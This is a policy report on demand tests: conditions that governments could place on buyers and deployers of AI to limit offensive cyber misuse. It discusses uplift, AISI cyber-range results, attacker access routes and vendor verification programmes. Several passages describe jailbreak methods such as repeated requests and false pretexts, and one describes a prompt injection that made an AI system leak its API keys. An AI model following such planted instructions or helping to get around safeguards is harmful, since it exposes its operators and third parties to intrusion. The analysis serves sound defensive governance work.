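# Demand tests for offensive cybersecurity risks from AI: what governments can require of buyers and deployers

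## What is a demand test, and what risk is it meant to reduce?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now find security flaws in software (vulnerabilities) and write programs that use them to break in (exploits). Much of this work is legitimate. A bank may hire testers to attack its payment system, for example, and the testers need working exploits because a flaw that nobody can exploit may not justify an emergency repair. A thief would need the same flaw and the same exploit to rob the bank, so the work is dual-use, meaning that it serves both defenders and attackers. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model, describes advances that strengthen defences and also enable attacks at unprecedented speed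 and scale.

The request itself often doesn't show whether it comes from the bank's tester or the thief. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two models from Anthropic, another leading developer. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic understood the trigger to be a method that amounted to asking a model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Programmers routinely make the same request. The tester and the thief differ in who they are and whether the target's owner has authorised the attack, which the text doesn't establish. The software that professionals use in mock attacks can also be used by either of them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and found that attackers were using frameworks designed for authorised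 testing (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

A developer that treats every customer the same must either refuse dual-use requests from the bank's testers or answer them for the thief. Some developers already vary their answers by customer. OpenAI, for example, has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber help to accounts it assesses as higher risk. A government could go further and place conditions on customers, by law or through its own contracts.

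### Three forms of demand test

A demand test is a condition that a buyer or deployer of AI must meet, or must make its supplier meet, before or during use. A buyer is any person or organisation that obtains access to a model, whether or not it pays. A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in its own operations or in a product for others. "Demand test" is not an established term, and lawyers, procurement officers and AI policy researchers each have their own names for parts of what it covers. These parts all apply to those who obtain and use AI, whereas most rules apply to those who develop it.

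Some demand tests assess the customer. Before the bank's security contractor gets a more capable or less guarded model, it has to show who it is, what it wants the model for, and that it can protect its account from theft. Several developers run such access programmes, which give verified customers a model with fewer cyber safeguards. The nearest established term is the know-your-customer check, which banks use to catch money launderers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they are in use, cites a proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government require such checks from companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI development. The paper also explains why the banking analogy fits the use of models less well than their training. Someone who trains a large model is typically a big, identifiable customer with a long-running job, whereas people who use a model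 send enormous numbers of small requests, many of them generated by other programs. An identity check at sign-up reveals little about those later requests.

Other demand tests are conditions that a purchaser imposes on the seller. For example, a ministry might refuse to buy a coding assistant until the seller provides the results of independent attempts to defeat its safeguards. Using procurement as a tool of governance is an established idea. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that a state buying military systems can turn its legal and policy aims into technical and contractual requirements, and so influence the product's design. Public testing of models does not replace these conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, evaluates advanced models but, as Raconteur points out, does not assess how a model will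 behave in a particular organisation's deployment.

The remaining form is a duty on the deployer while the system runs. Suppose the bank lets an AI agent, a model that takes actions on its own, probe the bank's network every night. Someone has to limit which machines the agent can reach, read the logs, and switch it off if it goes beyond what it was permitted to do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, addresses misuse at the deployment stage only indirectly, mainly by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use. The Act does not require them to anticipate new malicious uses, such as an outsider hijacking an agent.

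Each form of demand test is aimed at a different kind of thief. Checks on customers may stop a thief who applies for access under a false name. Tests that customers run on a product may hinder a thief who, without applying for access, tries to misuse one that a ministry has put on its website. Duties on deployers apply when a thief takes over the bank's own AI agent or works at the bank. None of these measures affects a thief who runs a downloaded model at home.

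### From developer to end user

How much a condition can achieve depends on where in the supply chain it applies. The chain starts with the developer, the company that trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. Training produces the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and gives customers access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to a server and get text back. A cloud provider often comes next. It rents out the servers and may also sell access to other companies' models under its own contracts. A product builder then connects the model to tools and sells the result. The last person in the chain is the user, who types the request.

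The bank's tester might use a product from a small security firm, which buys the model through a cloud provider, which has its own agreement with the developer. The developer may never learn the tester's name. Riegler and colleagues call this the "accountability horizon", a phrase from the legal scholars Cobbe, Veale and Singh, meaning that each company in a chain sees little beyond its immediate counterparties. Criminals also benefit from this limited visibility. Martin reports that the NCSC's November warning mentions illegal resellers of API access. A developer's checks on its own customers do nothing about a reseller's customers unless somebody notices the reselling.

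An open-weight model shortens the chain drastically, because anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, blocking and banning all require control over access, which the developer permanently loses on release. The developer can still train the model to decline harmful requests, but someone with the weights can often reverse that training easily. AISI's testers got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, without reversing its training, by repeating the request a few times until it complied.

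These protections are examples of safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Besides refusal training, closed models often have classifiers, which Anthropic describes as separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses of the main model. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak evaluations, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, a large improvement on the 59% refused by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still went through, and a patient attacker with a spare account can try repeatedly.

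A model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around it (tools, memory, instructions, checking steps) that turns it into a working system, and it can matter as much as the model. Riegler and colleagues tested this with a very small model of 1.2 billion parameters and a program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine vulnerabilities. With a full harness, including hand-written patterns for spotting suspicious code and a hand-made collection of inputs likely to crash the program, the system found all nine. Without those parts, the model triggered none of them, though it correctly pointed to the faulty line in two cases. The team had refined the harness against these same nine flaws, so the results show how much the harness mattered in this test but not how well the system would work on other software. The paper also cites work by Liu and colleagues in which the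 same model, much stronger than Riegler's, passed between 20% and 80% of 89 computing tasks, depending on the harness.

This is a problem for demand tests because a seller can check who buys the model, but the buyer may assemble the dangerous part afterwards. Riegler and colleagues argue that such a buyer, who builds a harness around another company's model, doesn't fit cleanly into any of the roles in the EU AI Act (provider, deployer, distributor, importer).

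### Uplift

Whether any of these conditions is worth its cost depends on how much an attacker gains from the system in question. The usual word for this gain is uplift. As a formula:

uplift = (chance of success with the system) − (chance of success with the best alternative still available)

Both chances must refer to the same attacker, the same target, and the same time and budget.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker's attempts to break into a company's network succeed 30% of the time with a restricted model, 25% with a freely available model and 5% with no AI. The restricted model's uplift is 30 − 25 = 5 percentage points. The free model is the right baseline because an attacker who cannot get the restricted model will download the free one. A customer check that turned away every such attacker would therefore prevent 50 break-ins per 1,000 attempts. Using no AI as the baseline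 would give an uplift of 25 points and overstate the number prevented as 250.

The alternative also changes over time. If the free model improved until it too gave a 30% chance, the uplift from the restricted model would fall to zero, even if the restricted model stayed the same. If the free model disappeared, the uplift would rise to 25 points. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which runs from 0 to 4, uses the same logic. A jailbreak scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result on a reasonable timescale. IT Brief New Zealand reports the company's example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. A model that identified the flaw before its public disclosure would have given attackers a major advantage, but one that finds it today gives them no advantage because ordinary scanners find it too.

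Uplift also varies by attacker. A beginner has few alternatives to AI, and so may gain a lot over their next best option even where an experienced intruder, who has good alternatives including their own skill, would gain almost nothing. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now writes and runs scripts on demand, and that the difficulty of installing it, which still deters some non-technical users, is shrinking fast.

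The condition about time and budget is included because AI can help an attacker who learns nothing new from it. The NCSC noted that the attacks it saw in the autumn exploited no novel weaknesses, and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. It still warned of greater speed, scale and persistence at lower cost. If an attacker can make ten attempts in the time one used to take, they gain a good deal even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed, and comparing single attempts would not show that gain.

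Jailbreak rates are a poor substitute for measuring uplift. Riegler and colleagues ran 225 automated attacks against each of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, asking for bomb instructions, a phishing email and help with hacking into a computer. An AI grader judged that 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 had succeeded, but one of the researchers read those responses and found no usable harmful content. Many were refusals that happened to follow the requested format. For GPT-4o, the grader put the success rate at 60.9% and the researcher put it at 45.8%. The exact rates deserve some caution because only one person read the responses and kept no record of the individual decisions, but three automated graders with a stricter rubric ranked the two models the same way. A purchaser who used the first grader's rates and rejected every model above 30% would have rejected both models,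 despite the difference between them.

### What current models can do

The best public evidence on models' cyber capabilities comes from AISI, which has tested models on cyber tasks since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners, succeeded at 73% of the expert-level challenges. No model had completed any of these before April 2025. However, each challenge tests only one skill, while a real intrusion requires dozens of linked steps.

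AISI built "The Last Ones", a cyber range, or simulated network, with real services and flaws. It represents a company with about 20 machines on four subnetworks, and the attack takes 32 steps. The model starts with a connection to the network but, according to The Decoder, no credentials. It has to find vulnerabilities, steal passwords or other credentials, move from machine to machine and finally reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each run is limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

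AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution of "The Last Ones" in April. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. At the end of that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and had also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no earlier model had solved. But "The Last Ones" was an easy target in important respects, because it had no defenders or defensive software, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had planted a route to the database.

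AISI's newest range, "Zero Energy", removes some of these advantages. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate account management systems for its corporate, management and research divisions, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Nobody planted a way in. The model starts on an outside machine without credentials and must recover the scrambled password of the research division's chief administrator account. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the counts at 12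 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments, and building or repairing their own tools, rather than by repeating known tricks. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. Still, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many caveats from the technical report. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. No security team, human or AI, was watching the network. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI had intended. The network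 also had no cloud services or real users.

AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the Zero Energy results are not uplift figures. They cover only the first term of the formula, what the system can do, and only for a model working alone. The results for "The Last Ones" allow something closer to the full subtraction. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, found that the best closed model solved this range in 7 of 10 attempts and Kimi K3, a Chinese model then due for open release, in 1 of 10. That is a difference of 60 percentage points between a model whose developer can restrict access and one that anyone could download once released. The figure is rough because each model had only ten attempts, and a skilled human might close much of the gap by steering the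 weaker model past the steps where it gets stuck. The figure also dates from July 2026, when AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

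## How do attackers get help from AI, and which routes pass through a buyer?

AISI's ranges show what a model can do against a simulated company. Evidence about real attackers comes mostly from developers, who search their services for misuse, ban the accounts responsible and publish selected cases. One of the fullest accounts is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in its cyber cases ranged from suspected Russian spies to a lone political activist, and all of them used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, the Claude models that Anthropic sells widely. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models.

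In each case, how the attacker reached the model matters most for demand tests. An attacker with their own account is the buyer and will ignore any duty placed on buyers, so a condition helps only if someone else checks it before granting access. An attacker who uses another organisation's account, product or server depends on that organisation's carelessness, and a government can place duties on the organisation. The table applies this distinction to seven routes.

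| Route to the model | Who could carry a duty | Check on the customer | Purchaser's condition on the seller | Duty on the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own account, opened under a false pretence | Nobody but the attacker | Yes, if it exposes the pretence | No | No |
| Jailbreak of a public model | Nobody but the attacker, unless the model sits inside another organisation's product | Only by keeping out known offenders | Yes, if the seller fixes the weakness for all customers | Only inside a product |
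| Stolen or resold access | The organisation that lost the key or password | Partly, by requiring secure accounts | Partly, by requiring spending caps and alerts | Yes |
| Another company's product | The product's builder and the organisations that use it | Partly, when the builder buys the model | Yes | Yes |
| Insider at a verified customer | The customer, as employer | Weakly, since the customer itself is honest | No | Yes |
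| Downloaded open-weight model | Nobody, unless a hosting company runs it | Only at the host | No | Only at the host |
| A state's own model | The state and its contractors | No | Only if the state buys from a company and sets terms | Only if the state binds itself |

Attackers often combine these routes. An attacker with a jailbreak still needs an account or a stolen key to use it. The suspected Russian spies in Anthropic's report used a commercial American model.

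### Accounts that attackers open themselves

A case study by OpenAI (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT users who wrote in Chinese, targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry and appeared to be working for Chinese intelligence. They used AI for writing scripts and for phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files). Their activity overlapped with what security firms had already published about known groups, and at least one account was registered with an email address that reportedly also sent phishing messages. Checking sign-ups against a shared list of such addresses might have caught that account, if somebody had already reported the address.

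Simple checks are easy to evade. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users in China, where the company does not allow access, who got in through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. They were running an online influence campaign, but hackers can use the same method. Bans also do little to hinder attackers who can quickly replace their accounts. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes automated systems that attackers use to register accounts, exploit free trials and move from one account to the next.

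Checking identity documents would make AI accounts harder for criminals to get, but criminals have ways around those checks too. One Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's report used bots to pass identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces, and kept the verified accounts for later. It also set up imitation verification pages to capture people's documents and logged-in sessions while they completed a genuine identity check. Neither scheme targeted AI accounts, but a developer that relied on the same kind of check would have the same weakness.

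Even when a user's identity is accurate, it may reveal little about their intent. Another of Anthropic's cases concerns Chinese-speaking operators, probably living in Changsha, who targeted roughly fifty organisations. They used Claude to search for flaws in a major security product and found several that were previously unknown. Two of the operators were undergraduates on a computing course, and one of these two had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive role at another. On paper, that is an ordinary start to a career in security. Anthropic's report also describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. An access programme that treated such rewards as evidence of good character would have counted them in the extortionist's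 favour.

Once an attacker has an account, the remaining obstacle is the model's safeguards, and attackers often get past these by lying about who they are. Google Threat Intelligence Group quotes a prompt in which the user claimed to be auditing an embedded device and told Gemini, Google's model, to act as a network security expert. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* describes a China-linked user who posed as a competitor in a capture-the-flag contest to get advice on exploiting particular software and email services. A ministry could make these lies less effective by testing products against them before buying, but only if the seller then changed the model for all its customers. The change would also make it harder for honest auditors and contestants to get help, because they write much the same prompts.

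### Stolen and resold access

An API key is a secret string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request, so the developer knows which account to bill. Anyone who copies the key can send requests in the customer's name. According to Anthropic, an attacker who steals a key can sell it, use computing power at the victim's expense, and hide, because the activity appears to be the victim's own.

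In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist working alone attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and ran the month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist wrote a program to find keys that organisations had left in their published software packages. Other software rotated among the keys so that the activist's requests blended in with those of the legitimate owners. Claude helped to develop and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, which many websites run on, and AI agents handled reconnaissance and code review. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took data that included party donor and member records. They then combined these records with material from older breaches to build a search engine for looking up people affiliated with the targeted political movement by name. Anthropic investigated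 and disrupted the campaign, but does not explain how it first detected it.

Criminals have used victims' keys in the same way. Anthropic traced several break-ins to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. The affiliates also stole victims' AI keys during the break-ins, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In a separate operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and contacted the authorities and the victims. It says that every stolen key came from a customer's systems, so better security at Anthropic would not have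 prevented the thefts.

Criminals now trade stolen access to AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a November report written with Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes groups that break into companies' cloud accounts and run AI models there. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, distinguishes the thieves from the "LLM Mixers", who pool and resell the stolen access. One such service charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left a victim company with a bill of almost $1 million (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). That monthly fee is about a third of the $168 cost of AISI's median successful run against Zero Energy, though the resold models may be weaker than the one AISI tested. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in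 live ops*, reports that the average marketplace price of stolen AI accounts more than doubled during the year.

A duty on buyers would clearly apply here to the legitimate organisation that lost the key, which could have protected it better. Sugue lists Google's advice, which includes spending caps, quotas for each model, keys restricted to specified uses, and login methods that resist phishing. A spending cap would have been effective in one case that Google investigated, where the thieves made more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours. It would have done much less against the activist, who spread requests over many keys to look normal. Scanning published software for exposed keys would have helped more in that case.

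The duty would also need to reach organisations that do not think of themselves as AI users. In several of Google's cases, the victim had never switched on AI services, and the intruders did so after entering the victim's cloud account. Mitchell describes an intruder who then asked for higher limits on graphics hardware. A rule for everyone who rents cloud services, or one requiring cloud providers to confirm the first activation of an AI service with the account's owner, would have covered these victims.

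Some buyers unknowingly give thieves their AI credentials. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered cheap access to Claude but gave customers a different model. The software those customers installed stole their Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. A requirement to buy only through developer-authorised channels would protect an organisation from this particular fraud and would be cheap to follow.

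### Products and insiders

Companies that build products on a model hold their own keys to it, and their products may be easier to fool than the model's developer. The Russian-speaking group that had defeated identity checks also attacked an AI vendor that ran an automated system for evaluating software. The group hid instructions in material that the system processed, and the system revealed its credentials, including the vendor's keys for several developers' models. The group then switched its own attacks to those keys and tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Governments could have limited the loss by, for instance, forbidding deployers to store working keys where an AI system that reads outsiders' text can reach them. A customer of the vendor could also have asked for a test of this weakness before signing a contract.

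Neither measure works when the builder is a criminal. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes a toolkit that its sellers advertised as custom-made AI, but that ran on public models such as Gemini. Its buyers were not going to demand safeguards. Only the companies supplying the underlying models, or the owners of any keys the sellers had stolen, could have interfered.

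The group that robbed the AI vendor also tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of them failed. Anthropic warns that attackers are targeting vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes to gain access to restricted models.

None of Anthropic's cyber cases involves an employee who abused a verified customer's access. That is weak evidence that such abuse doesn't happen, because an insider's requests would look much like assigned work. Suppose a tester at the bank's security contractor asks for an exploit against a payment system. The developer sees a verified customer doing its stated work. Only the contractor knows whether the tester was assigned that target, so a duty to compare the logs with the assignments would have to fall on the contractor.

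### Open-weight models and states

Attackers who use open-weight models sometimes also use a company's service. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine phishing automation intended to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI could see this preparation, but would not have seen any phishing then run on DeepSeek.

Companies that host AI models can also control access to them. Google says APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used malware against Ukraine that queried a language model for the commands it needed to steal documents. It was the first malware Google had seen querying a language model in live operations. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) identifies the model as Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, which the malware reached through the hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face could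 therefore cut off the malware's access, and a customer check there could have applied. Neither would have been possible if APT28 had run the model on its own server.

Harnesses circulate as freely as model weights do. Several groups in Anthropic's report used public attack frameworks or built their own versions of them. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* mentions an attack on Taiwan by suspected China-linked groups. The Israeli company Dream concluded that AI agents in that attack had used open-source harnesses for everything from reconnaissance to stealing data, and had then moved on to the government's IT suppliers.

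A state can rent a model instead of training its own. The suspected Russian spies, whom Anthropic's evidence links to the group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, concentrated in Ukraine and Europe. Their AI agents watched for signs that security products had recognised the group's malware, then rewrote it until the products no longer recognised it. Intruders normally have to rebuild their tools once defenders learn to detect them, and the agents took over most of that rebuilding. People still chose the targets and refined the agents' instructions.

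Governments also obtain models openly for offensive work. Just Security describes Pentagon agreements with eight companies in the AI industry that prepared the way for their models to run on classified systems. It also cites press reports that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos in offensive operations. A presidential memorandum has since ordered a programme in which private companies may carry out cyber operations, under federal control, against foreign criminal groups. The state is the buyer here, and the article proposes conditions the government could set for itself and its contractors, including tests on realistic cyber ranges, tamper-proof logs and stronger penalties for breaking a contract. These conditions could prevent an American operation from going wrong, but they would not affect a hostile government that uses its own model.

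### Limits of the evidence

A developer sees only what happens on its own service. Attackers use several models at once, so investigators get "just a glimpse" of an operation, OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told reporters, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers who use different models at different stages of their work. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported finding a zero-day exploit, which is code that attacks a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped write the code, because it had textbook formatting and an invented severity score, but did not believe the model was Gemini. Another company may have logged the relevant conversation without recognising it, or the criminals may have used a downloaded model that left no log with anyone.

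Government agencies usually start with the victim. Britain's NCSC could report a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks this autumn, and Taiwan's government could announce that it had been hit, but the traces on a victim's network rarely show whether the attacker paid for a model, stole access to one or downloaded one. Developers' reports often omit this detail too. Anthropic doesn't explain how the suspected Russian spies got access to Claude, so we can't tell from this case whether a stricter identity check would have stopped them.

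The published cases also "aren't typical misuse", according to Anthropic, but the most notable and novel activity it has found. In a broader study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concludes that attackers are using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. However, the study includes only accounts that left enough detail for a thorough assessment. Its longer version contains 13,873 observations of malicious activity, or about 17 per account. Attackers who asked one or two questions and left are probably underrepresented, which would make attackers look more advanced on average than they are.

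Anthropic also does not measure uplift over the best alternative, because its baseline is no AI. It prominently claims in its report that individuals can now run campaigns that used to need a team. This may well be true of AI in general, and Anthropic's cases support it, but the cases do not show how much less the same people would have achieved with the best free model. Automation is also a poor guide to harm, since a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

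Anthropic reports finding no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. It points to safeguards that greatly reduce the ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks, and these may have worked. But Mythos was not generally available, and a small group of users produces few cases with or without safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer catches 1 in 10,000 ordinary accounts in malicious cyber activity each year. A restricted programme with 2,000 customers who were just as likely to misuse the model would be expected to produce 0.2 cases a year, and none in about four years out of five. The failed attempts to reach the unreleased Claude model are better evidence for Anthropic's controls, because a capable attacker was definitely trying. However, Anthropic's report does include one case of illicit distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, that involved a Fable-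 or Mythos-class model.

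## What must customers prove today to get AI with fewer cyber safeguards?

The access programmes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run for security professionals are the most complete working examples of tests that customers must pass. They exist because the companies' ordinary products restrict cyber work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that its generally available models block most cyber work because it is dual-use. Ordinary customers can still use Claude to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts, but a tester who needs to confirm that an exploit works will probably be refused.

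### Where the idea came from

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed "differential access", in which developers would steer AI's cyber capabilities towards defenders and away from attackers. Its approaches ranged from promoting wide access to low-risk capabilities, to vetting the users of riskier ones, to withholding the most dangerous from nearly everyone. It wanted some defenders to have even the most dangerous capabilities, so that they could prepare before attackers obtained something similar.

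Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, was close to the strict end. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and other companies received the unreleased Mythos model at the launch (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). Anthropic said it wanted to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The initial group had about 50 organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The organisations that joined in June included power, water and healthcare companies and, according to the Financial Times, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

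OpenAI gave more people access sooner. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Glasswing with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which added new tiers in April. Users who passed more verification could use more capable models, up to GPT-5.4-Cyber.

A head start is useful only if defenders repair what they find. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported on 6 October that Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities. Two days later Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. OpenAI's work with open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, gives an idea of the gap between finding and fixing. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, this work has found 1,885 issues in 65 projects and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458. That is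 about one accepted patch for every four issues, although one patch may fix several issues and others may still be awaiting review.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program in the spring of 2026 with one level of access and split it into three tiers in October. The table is based on the company's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, as of early December. Penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into a system, and a red team is a group that plays the attacker in such tests. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof besides a password. Phishing-resistant forms, such as a physical security key, do not work on a fake login page.

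| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development, building offensive tools | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
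| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Verified identity and a description of the security work | The same, plus proof of security credentials | The same, plus authority to test such systems and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Security controls the customer attests | Multi-factor authentication; API keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant authentication; keys replaced every seven days; company-domain accounts; company-controlled devices; limits on outbound network traffic; background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
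| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier forbids some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Approved customers still get some refusals, which Anthropic says it is working to reduce.

To get Red Team Access for its own red team, a company must show that it takes security seriously, for instance with a current certificate under the ISO 27001 security standard or a paid programme for reporting flaws that has run for at least a year. It must also name the team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and demonstrate the team's competence through professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report. A government red team must provide the same information about itself, its authorisations and its competence, but does not have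 to prove that it has a wider security programme.

Under Anthropic's user caps, a customer may add only named members of the team described in its application, and each of its account administrators counts toward the cap of 75 or 25. If a customer using Claude Console, Anthropic's interface for API customers, exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose the special access until the customer is back within the limit. A small, known group is easier for an employer to supervise and gives an outsider fewer accounts to steal.

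The rule on API keys addresses the thefts that Anthropic found in its misuse cases. The ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks. A seven-day expiry would have limited that to one week at most, which is still ample time for an attacker with fast AI agents. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting static or long-lived API keys for Defense Access and will require phishing-resistant authentication there too. It recommends workload identity federation, in which a customer's software proves its identity to a trusted service and receives a credential that soon expires. For Claude Console customers, Anthropic can enforce the rule itself, because a workspace stays inactive until its settings comply.

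Customers must also accept data retention so Anthropic can look for misuse. This partly answers the objection that an identity check at sign-up reveals little about later requests. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) draws a comparison with banks, which identify each customer, establish what their normal activity looks like and watch for departures from it. Retention is a drawback for testers because their prompts may describe a client's unrepaired flaws. Some organisations are already allowed to use Anthropic's most capable models with zero data retention, and they can keep this exemption for internal work in the programme. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

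The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Members of Project Glasswing moved into this tier without needing new approval for current models, according to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

Approval in any tier covers only internal use, meaning work on the customer's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as independent bug bounty work under a company's published rules. Serving clients requires separate approval for each service or product. In a managed service, the customer's staff operate Claude and give clients only finished work they have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can neither instruct the model nor see its raw output, if data retention is on. It does not yet accept products that let users prompt the model. Anthropic explained in August that misuse is most likely when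 someone can steer the model directly, and much less likely when they receive only a patch or an alert. A customer that serves clients without approval can lose its place in the programme.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak Access. A company that joins accepts an addendum to its ordinary service contract, which shows the customer's promises and the consequences of breaking them more clearly than a help page does. The terms OpenAI attached to its application form in August 2026 had six clauses, with three more for government work.

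The first clause is a warranty, a contractual promise that everything in the customer's application is correct. The customer must also tell OpenAI about any material change. Giving false information or failing to correct outdated information is a material breach, so OpenAI can act against a customer who lied about its business without showing that the customer attacked anyone. The warranty does little to deter a criminal who applied under a false name, since OpenAI would have nobody to sue.

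The second clause limits use to legitimate, defensive and authorised security work by the customer's own personnel. The third defines abuse to include exploitation, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine inside a network. Penetration testers also do these things, but the clause exempts authorised testing as long as it does not enable real-world harm. The customer does not have to send OpenAI the permission for each target.

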